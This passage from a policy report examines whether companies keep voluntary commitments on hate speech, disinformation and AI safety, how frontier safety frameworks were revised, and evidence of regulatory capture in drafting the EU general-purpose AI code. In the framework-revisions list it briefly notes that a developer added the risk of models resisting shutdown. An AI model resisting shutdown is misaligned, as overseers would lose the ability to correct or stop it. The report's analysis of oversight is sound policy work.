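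A contract could have the same effect if a federal agency included the accord in its AI purchase terms. None of the companies has announced such a term.

The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law. Congress already had several proposals for binding rules. A few days before the signing, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, unveiled a bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The FTC could enforce these duties without having to prove that a company had deceived anyone.

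Schatz and his fellow Democrats Mark Warner and Andy Kim wanted more, and around the time of the signing they tried to force a Senate vote on a bill to create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). The bill would require developers to share every new model with the federal government before releasing it. In July, Warner had drafted a related bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would put an AI risk board inside NIST and define frontier models by how dangerous their capabilities are instead of by the computing power used to train them.

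The sharing requirement in the senators' bill would turn existing soft law into a binding obligation. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models before release, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The administration kept the terms confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. Schatz told Grube that the companies building the technology should not regulate themselves, but the accord's pledges were still voluntary in December.

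## Whether companies keep complying

The White House accord is only about two months old, so it is too early to know whether its signatories will keep their promises. Platforms have been making similar promises since 2016 and AI companies since 2023, which is long enough to check whether companies keep complying after public attention fades, the government changes or their interests shift.

Suppose an AI developer promises that outside experts will test every new model. It may say that it does this but let no one check. It may hire experts only for the one launch that journalists are following, or only while a legislature is considering a bill that would require testing. Its compliance is durable if outside experts still test its models two years later, when the bill has failed and a rival is about to launch first.

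To measure whether companies keep complying, researchers have to check what a company does as well as what it reports, and repeat those checks as the pressure on the company changes. Very few have managed to do this.

### Test complaints about hate speech

The longest series of measurements covers the code on illegal hate speech that four companies agreed with the European Commission in 2016. In each monitoring round, civil society groups and a few public bodies reported posts they considered illegal, then recorded how quickly the platforms reviewed each post and whether they removed it.

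| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The early rise was a success for a code with no fines, and ITPro's *European Commission says tech giants are more effectively examining illegal hate speech* reported it as one. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) gives the later figures. In the 2022 round, 36 organisations sent 3,634 notices over about six weeks. Only TikTok reviewed a larger share within a day than it had the year before. Facebook reviewed 63.8% within a day and Twitter 54.3%. Every company still met the code, which asked them to review only a majority of notices within a day, so a platform could slow down considerably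 and still comply.

The organisations sent some notices through the form open to any user and others through special channels for trusted reporters. In 2022 the removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for the special channels, and in 2021 the gap was 13.5 points. Platforms may have taken more care when they knew an expert was watching. The method may also explain part of the gap, because organisations often used the special channels to resubmit posts that a platform had left up after an ordinary report.

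The averages have other limits. The organisations chose which posts to report, so the sample does not represent hate speech in general, and Facebook disagreed with them on 15.5% of the cases it received. The group of companies also changed as Instagram, Snapchat and Dailymotion joined in 2018 and TikTok in 2020, according to the European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*.

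The Commission ran no monitoring round in 2023 or 2024. It ran the next one in November and December 2025, after the revised code had become a benchmark under the Digital Services Act. Platforms again reviewed most notices within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). The Commission considered it enough to review 50% in that time, although the revised code also includes a goal of two-thirds. Only five of the twelve signatories received any relevant notices, and all of the five except X disputed a significant share of them or classified them as errors.

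Electron Libre reported a slight decline in the share of content that platforms removed, from roughly 64% in 2022 to 60.6% in 2025. The Commission rules out comparing the two years because it changed the method so much. The only long data series on platform conduct therefore ended just as the code gained legal weight, when it would have been most useful.

### What platforms reported about disinformation

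The disinformation code has no comparable test. Its signatories report on themselves, and researchers have mostly graded the reports.

In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) examined the first full set of reports, 859 pages that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. Two coders independently compared each answer with what the code asked for and scored it from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The average score was 1.9. Of the answers that required an explanation, 55% were incomplete, and of those that required figures, 64% lacked some of them. Some of the figures the platforms supplied were hard to believe. TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5% on its own platforms.

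These scores measure how well companies reported, so a platform doing good work could still score poorly. They also cover only the first round, and companies may have learned the format since.

Botan and Meyer (2025) worked for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* grades Meta, Microsoft, Google and TikTok on eight commitments, based on reports for the first half of 2024. Two reviewers graded each service, checking claims against outside sources where they could. Of the 32 grades, four were high, sixteen partial and twelve low. Microsoft got a low grade on all eight commitments, though Botan and Meyer cautioned that its services carry different risks.

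They also surveyed 91 experts. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) draws on the replies from fact-checkers, who assessed 50 agreements with platforms, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram. The fact-checkers rarely learned whether a platform had labelled or demoted a post because of their work, and Botan concluded that cooperation was "more performative than substantive". The grades depend heavily on judgement, as the 2025 report gave Google a high grade on two fact-checking commitments and Botan gave it a partial grade on both.

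A few researchers have checked whether the reports were true. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) says in a summary of its findings that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had reported "additional fact-checking coverage" with organisations that denied having such agreements. Platforms pay many EFCSN members, which gives them an interest in the result, but a supposed partner can easily expose a false claim of partnership. The German-Austrian Digital Media Observatory compared Meta's and TikTok's promises with what happened during the 2024 elections and judged their measures insufficient. Its examples include deepfakes that defamed political opponents and calls to vote that appeared on platforms that officially banned political advertising.

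Nobody has measured whether the code reduces disinformation. Signatories promised to develop indicators for this within nine months, but Mündges and Park report that they missed the deadline. EU DisinfoLab (2026) complained in July 2026 that counts of labels and deleted posts measure activity, and that nobody has defined success. The group also complained that the code has no real means of holding platforms to their commitments, and that the Digital Services Board did not mention the code at its latest meeting.

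Independent audits, which now also cover the disinformation code, should provide better evidence of compliance. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, five of the seven large platforms that signed the hate speech code had auditors cover it in 2025. TikTok did not, and X gave no results for individual commitments.

### Exits and smaller promises

Twitter had stopped complying with the disinformation code before it left in May 2023. Its report that year received the lowest possible score on every measure, with many sections empty and others apparently copied from its website. The company dropped its commitments under Elon Musk, who had bought it in October 2022 and had different interests from its previous owners. Because the code was voluntary, nobody could make him keep them.

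The other large platforms stayed, but promised less. In January 2025, a few weeks before the Commission recognised the code, they published new lists of the measures they would accept. Democracy Reporting International compared these with their 2022 lists and found that the average had fallen by 31%, from about 77 measures to 53, out of a possible 132. Measures that support fact-checkers fell most, by 64%.

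| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |

The approaching audits probably explain part of this. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures for users, and said terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. Its reason for dropping fact-checking was weaker, because it called those measures disproportionate to its risks although its own risk assessment had classified election misinformation as a high risk. Politics may also have played a part, since Donald Trump returned to office that month and many American companies were distancing themselves from content moderation.

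Companies sometimes keep doing what a measure requires after they drop it. LinkedIn, for example, said in its risk assessment that it used outside fact-checkers. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they ban such advertising, or were about to. Bing's withdrawal from the commitments on malicious deepfakes and manipulative AI-generated content is harder to explain this way.

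TikTok kept some fact-checking commitments on condition that similar services did the same. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), EFCSN objected to platforms that abandon commitments but still present themselves as signatories. The complaint is reasonable because the public can no longer tell from the word "signatory" which promises a company has made.

Meta has cut back fact-checking most outside Europe. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. It kept nearly all its EU fact-checking commitments but said it would keep reviewing them. On 9 September 2026 it began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking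 with Community Notes* (2026). Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. If Meta made the same change in the EU, most of the agreements in Botan's survey would be at risk.

### AI companies and their promises of 2023

There is less evidence on AI companies. In the most systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight promises to President Biden into 30 indicators and searched the companies' public documents up to December 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

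The 16 signatories averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only that July, scored lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its individual company scores match only the 17%. Every company had published its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

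Under this method, silence counts as failure, even though a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. However, a company could earn a point while also acting against the promise. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some abuse. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

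The scores do not show that the promises changed how companies behaved. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. A company that promises to keep doing what it already does can comply without effort, at least until its interests change. The researchers scored each company only once, so they could not tell whether compliance lasted.

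### Safety frameworks and their revisions

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and three colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI used 65 criteria to compare twelve of the companies' safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. One that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. Most frameworks did not quantify how much risk was acceptable.

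The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked a panel of experts to grade companies more broadly, including on their conduct. The highest overall grade was a C+ in both the summer and winter 2025 editions. Both organisations want stricter rules and chose their standards accordingly. A high score from SaferAI would also show only that a company had written a good plan.

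What a company does when its plan becomes inconvenient is better evidence of durability. Several companies revised theirs in 2025 and 2026:

- **OpenAI** stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025 and moved it to its ordinary usage rules. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.
- **Anthropic** narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models in May 2025, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time.
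- **xAI** published a draft in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months, and published it in August.
- **Google DeepMind** added harmful manipulation and the risk of models resisting shutdown in September 2025.
- **Anthropic** gave up its central promise in February 2026. Since 2023 it had committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. In the new version it promised to delay only under narrower conditions, mainly when it was ahead of its rivals, and to publish regular risk reports.

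A revision does not always break a promise, since companies wrote these documents early, expected to change them, and have sometimes made them stricter. The timing of a change is often more revealing than its content. A company that loosens a requirement years before it applies may have learned something, but one that does so days before has probably found the requirement hard to meet. Anthropic's May 2025 change is open to that suspicion, although the company could say it needed to define the standard precisely before using it.

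OpenAI's clause about rivals and TikTok's condition each let the company drop its promise if competitors drop theirs, so one defection can release everyone. Anthropic's 2026 revision is based on the similar argument that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful developers. That may be true, but such promises are weakest in a close race, when outsiders would most want companies to keep them.

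Outside commitments can restore a practice that a company has dropped. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025. A few months later, it signed the EU code for general-purpose models, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation.

### Evidence from chemical plants and factories

Researchers have studied voluntary promises for longer in environmental regulation, where governments collect data on pollution whether or not a company has promised anything.

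After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry faced the threat of much stricter regulation. In 1989 its trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes on safety and pollution. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspectors and did not expel companies that ignored the codes.

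In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the costs to others.

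Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data do not capture. Companies also reported their own emissions. The study ends before the association began to require outside certification in the 2000s, so it provides little evidence about the later programme.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves. These facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record. They also kept the promise better if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

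The last finding does not mean that enforcement is harmful, since all these facilities were subject to a binding statute with penalties, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their results show a difference between being watched and being threatened, which people often treat as the same thing. A company that makes a promise only to escape an immediate threat may lose interest in keeping it when the threat passes.

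### Do soft rules need a credible penalty?

Many lawyers and officials believe that soft rules work only when backed by a credible threat of a penalty. This belief combines three claims, and the evidence supports some better than others.

One claim is that companies neglect promises when nobody can punish them. Responsible Care supports this, as does Twitter's record before it left the disinformation code. Platforms under the hate speech code faced no fines from the code itself, but they did face the threat of legislation. Germany passed a law in 2017 that allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to handle illegal content, and the Commission had warned that it might also legislate. Between 2016 and 2020, platforms more than doubled the share of notices they reviewed in time. This improvement supports the idea that the threat of legislation encourages compliance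 more than it undermines it.

A second claim is that a credible penalty makes companies comply. Audits under the Digital Services Act offer some support. According to Compact, negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second yearly cycles. However, four more platforms joined in the second cycle, and the companies pay their own auditors.

Under the hate speech code, however, review rates fell in 2021 and 2022, after the Commission had proposed the Act and while legislators were agreeing on it. Platforms may have been complying to avoid legislation, and lost that incentive once legislation was coming anyway. The new penalties did not yet apply, so platforms were under little pressure for a time. Staff cuts and the pandemic are other possible causes.

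Penalties for breaking promises can also fail by leading companies to promise less, especially if they can withdraw freely. As the disinformation code gained legal weight, its signatories accepted fewer measures. California's SB 53 gives AI developers the same incentive to promise less.

The third claim, that only penalties work, is the weakest. The strongest counterexample is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Companies adopt it voluntarily, and no government fines them for dropping it. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones.

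The example is limited because the facilities also faced a legal threat under the Clean Air Act, and because companies that care more about pollution may be more likely to seek certification. But companies in Responsible Care were also regulated, and they did no better than non-members. An important difference is that outside auditors checked ISO 14001 holders, and a company that failed could lose a certificate that its customers valued.

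A promise needs someone outside the company to check it and some loss if the company breaks it, though the loss need not be a fine. AI companies' safety promises mostly lack both. Customers rarely ask whether a developer has followed its safety framework, and until recently few outsiders had the access to find out.

### What nobody has counted in India

Evidence is scarcest for India. No public figures show how many platforms labelled deepfakes between March 2024 and February 2026, when labelling was only advisory. The IT ministry requested status reports in March 2024 that could have provided this data, but it soon dropped the request and has not published any answers it received.

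Large platforms in India publish monthly reports on the complaints they receive and the content they remove. These reports would not show whether a platform had labelled a lawful deepfake, because it would have had no reason to remove the video. Officials also did not publish a way to check the promise they said X had made after the Grok dispute.

We therefore cannot tell whether the advisories failed and India needed a rule, or whether platforms were already complying and the rule only recorded the fact. The government could test how well the new rule works at little cost by using the hate speech code's method. Researchers could upload a few hundred realistic AI-made videos to each platform, declare half of them as synthetic, count how many the platform labels, and repeat the test every six months. But without a count from before February 2026, nobody will be able to measure how much the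 change from advice to obligation achieved.

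## Regulatory capture in advisories and codes

Wang and colleagues suspected that the first signatories of the 2023 White House commitments scored well partly because the commitments already suited their business. High compliance can therefore mean that a code changed how companies behave, or that companies shaped the code so that they would not have to change. When critics think an industry has shaped a rule for its own benefit, they call it regulatory capture.

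### What counts as capture

Scholars usually trace the idea of regulatory capture to the economist George Stigler. In a 1971 article, he argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which can protect people already in a trade from newcomers. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article.

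Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is a real danger but argue that scholars diagnose it too easily. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should:

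1. state what the public interest was, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Suppose a ministry drafts an advisory asking platforms to remove cloned voices within a day, and the final version gives them a week. The platforms benefit either way, so whether this is capture depends on why the ministry changed the deadline. If its own tests showed that platforms made too many mistakes when given only a day, it was not capture. If the platforms got the extra time by exaggerating their costs, and a one-day deadline would have served the public better, the change looks like capture. Even then, one concession would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires a consistent or repeated pattern.

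Proof of motive does not establish capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways. He expected the commission that enforced it to come to share the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

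Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rules were scrapped or replaced. Stigler worried about companies that acquire rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which companies get officials to weaken rules or enforce them less. Most complaints about AI codes are about corrosive capture.

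A regulator can consult companies, or rely on what they know, without being captured. Only the developer knows what an unreleased model can do, and officials who never ask will write bad rules. A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* warned that excluding industry "sets the table for ignorant policy". However, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies supplying this expertise have a stake in the rules. Officials can ask a developer how long a safety test takes and check the answer with someone else, but they should judge for themselves how much testing the law should require.

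### When the government does the steering

A government may also use its influence over platforms to do what it cannot lawfully do itself, such as suppress lawful criticism. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture does not cover this, because it requires the industry to act for its own benefit. But capture and this kind of government pressure can occur together. A platform might quietly remove posts that embarrass a minister, and the minister might drop a plan for stricter rules.

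The three tests still work with small changes. The legal limit on the government's power replaces the public interest, and the question becomes whether officials intended to get round that limit and caused the platform to act. The American case on Rhode Island's book commission met all three tests, partly because the wholesaler admitted why it had withdrawn the books. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* could not link particular removals to particular officials. Anyone bringing this charge over the Indian advisory of October 2026 on "misleading" posts about protests would face the same difficulty, since they would have to show that platforms removed lawful posts because of it.

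### Why soft law might invite capture

Critics have good reason to think advisories and codes are especially easy to capture, though formal rule-making offers less protection than their argument implies. A ministry can write an advisory or code after talking privately to a few companies, without giving reasons, and the result is hard to challenge in court. If the text later becomes binding, terms the companies negotiated when little seemed to be at stake become the legal baseline. Formal rule-making makes this harder because officials usually have to consult the public, explain their decisions and defend the rule before a judge.

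Seven companies negotiated the first White House commitments, but soft law can involve many more people. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 public comments on 40 US consultations about AI, many of which led to guidance or reports. They set aside more than 10,000 comments of less than two pages, most of them from individuals. Among the 2,664 they analysed, those from businesses cited less evidence than others of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. They did not study private meetings, and earlier research they review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final US rules.

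Companies also lobby in private over statutes. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that large technology firms had used privileged access to keep much-needed requirements for the most general models out of the AI Act. If that is right, lobbying during the formal process helped create the gaps that a voluntary code later had to fill. Another reason for the gaps, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), is that legislators added the concept of general-purpose AI late and left its rules underspecified.

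A duty to respond to comments does not guarantee that the comments will change the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Its author argued that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make a rule easier to defend in court. The experts who drafted the EU's AI code had no duty to respond to comments, but they added short explanations of their changes to the second draft. When explanations are voluntary, drafters can leave out the awkward ones.

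Courts are better at stopping officials who go too far than officials who do too little. The French banks' association could ask a court whether the European Banking Authority's guidelines exceeded its powers. A campaign group that finds a code too weak would struggle to name a law that the drafters had broken, and would have much the same trouble with a weak formal rule. Court review therefore offers little protection against corrosive capture, whether or not the text is binding.

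The critics' strongest argument concerns the legal baseline. Model providers may rely on the EU code to show they comply with the AI Act, so a concession in the code can weaken the duty in practice. To demand more from a signatory, the AI Office would have to explain why a text the Commission had approved was not enough.

### How the EU code was drafted

The EU's code for general-purpose AI is the best case for testing these claims, because several drafts are public and campaigners obtained some of the lobbying documents. The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and opened the process on 30 September with nearly 1,000 of them, including model providers, companies that build on the models, civil society groups, rights holders, academics and independent experts.

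The Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. By contrast, the signatories of the disinformation code wrote it themselves.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had a tight drafting schedule. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft of 14 November 2024, and the chairs received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second draft appeared on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January 2025, and the third on 11 March, with comments due by 30 March. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, more than two months late. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025)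 reports that some civil society groups welcomed the inclusive process but found its speed and technical demands a barrier.

In each drafting round, the AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The European Commission justified this in its account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by calling providers the "main addressees" of the code. It also promised to share the minutes with all participants.

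Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, drew on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. It made several criticisms:

- Fifteen of the companies on the reported list for the provider workshops were American, nearly half of the total.
- According to the groups' sources, the AI Office never sent the promised minutes to the other participants.
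- In the general meetings, other participants submitted questions through an online tool and voted on them. They could not unmute themselves.
- Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when, one participant said, organisers told them that only minor changes were possible.
- The consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had business ties to model providers. Wavestone, for example, had won a partner award from Microsoft.

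The consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, and a professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The complaint about access is stronger. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels", according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of separate workshops. The Commission's better defence is that providers had to apply the code and knew most about testing models. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators the arrangement was a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

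Google complained of the opposite in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Other stakeholders were more numerous, but a workshop with the chairs gives a participant more influence than one vote among hundreds on an online question.

### What changed between the drafts

The clearest change concerned discrimination. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required every signatory to assess five risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft asked in their lobbying papers for the discrimination assessment to become optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had used identical wording.

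The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". A company had to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Campaigners objected in a letter to the Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the draft had also made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including its rapporteur Brando Benifei, complained that the drafts overturned the legislators' intent.

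The final code names the four remaining risks and tells companies to look for others, including threats to fundamental rights.

The copyright rules also softened. Under the second draft, companies were expected to check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. Under the third, they had only to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had argued that the earlier version reversed the burden of proof.

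The EU's final code for general-purpose AI kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with two exceptions. Under the first draft, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. Industry bodies called the outside assessments in the third draft burdensome, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, criticised the third draft for narrowing the list of risks but found that it had made opting out of outside assessment harder than before.

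The final code also leaves risk tiers to each company, a change that has received less attention. The second draft had asked for tiers that, where possible, used "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Corporate Europe Observatory does not discuss this change. The chairs may simply have concluded that the science was not ready for a common scale.

The Commission faced pressure until the end of the drafting. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused it in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the closing stage. About 40 academics and civil society groups, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, warned it against giving in to industry, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. The US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code.

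Meta then refused to sign the code. This shows that the largest companies did not get everything they wanted, but it is weak evidence against capture. The code needed signatories, so every large provider, including those that later signed, had leverage over the drafters because it could threaten to stay out. Google signed. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals "than where it began", but it still objected to parts of the text.

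### Lobbying before and after the code

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed policy experts in January and February 2024, before the EU had adopted the AI Act or California had passed SB 53. They held 17 interviews, mostly about the United States, and contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked which methods companies were using to influence policy:

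| Method | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by steering attention to particular risks | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or never come, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One expert feared that voluntary announcements, such as company safety policies and the White House commitments, were setting the agenda for regulation. California later based its law on safety frameworks that companies had invented, which supports the expert's concern. This was not necessarily capture, because the legislature also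 made the frameworks enforceable.

Wei and colleagues also collected figures on lobbying. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In the EU that year, 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures measure access, but not what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it.

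More recent research has the same limit. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate influence and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and cases in which companies broke existing laws or stretched their meaning. The count covers only what journalists reported around these four events. A company may repeat a slogan to weaken a rule, but the slogan alone does not show that officials changed anything because of it.

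*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen EU rules on data and AI, with what large technology companies had asked for. This is a better method than counting meetings because it can show whether policy moved towards the industry. It cannot by itself rule out that officials wanted the same changes for their own reasons, and the Commission had openly made competitiveness a priority.

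### Whether compliance costs favour large companies

Start-ups often suspect that a burdensome rule benefits the large companies it appears to target. When the Indian ministry asked companies in March 2024 to get permission for under-tested models, start-ups said that only large firms could afford the paperwork. Economists have found similar effects elsewhere. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman argues that the cost of proving a drug safe and effective weighs more on small innovators than on established companies, and that the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

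The Indian start-ups had a good argument about costs but no evidence of capture. The ministry wrote its letter after a row over Google's chatbot, and nothing public suggests that large platforms asked for it. The episode is closer to ordinary lobbying by the start-ups, who got the demand withdrawn within two weeks.

India's rules of 2026 raise the same problem less visibly. A platform that must remove content within three hours of an order needs somebody on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so covering even one position takes more than four people working 40 hours each. The expense would be negligible for Google but significant for a start-up with ten employees. The government could ease this by limiting the shortest deadlines to large platforms, as it already does with the duty to check users' declarations.

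The laws on frontier AI mostly avoid the problem because California's heaviest duties and the EU code's safety chapter apply only to a handful of developers. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another suspected that large companies like laws that codify their existing practices because rivals then have to match their spending. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors, though they have used existing rules to their advantage.

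European start-ups opposed the EU code. In June 2025, 33 founders and investors called it incomplete, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU rules for general-purpose AI model developers are ready*. They objected that companies could not comply with rules still under debate, a complaint more about uncertainty than about protection for incumbents.

### How much capture the evidence shows

The change on discrimination comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Two companies asked for it in writing and the next draft contained it, so there is good evidence of intent, action and a shift in policy. The evidence that their requests caused the change is weaker, because the chairs also had hundreds of other submissions and pressure from the US government to consider, and nobody has published the chairs' reasons.

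The public interest is the hardest part to establish. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested measuring it by what legislators intended. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which supports Benifei and his colleagues. But the definition also limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and small, simple models can also discriminate against job applicants. The drafters could therefore have moved discrimination off the main list in good faith.

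The softer copyright rules and the other evidence here are enough to suspect weak and corrosive capture of parts of the code, but not to support a charge of strong capture. Companies still have to admit outside evaluators, which the industry bodies had resisted, and the public is better off with the code than with only the vague duties in Article 55.

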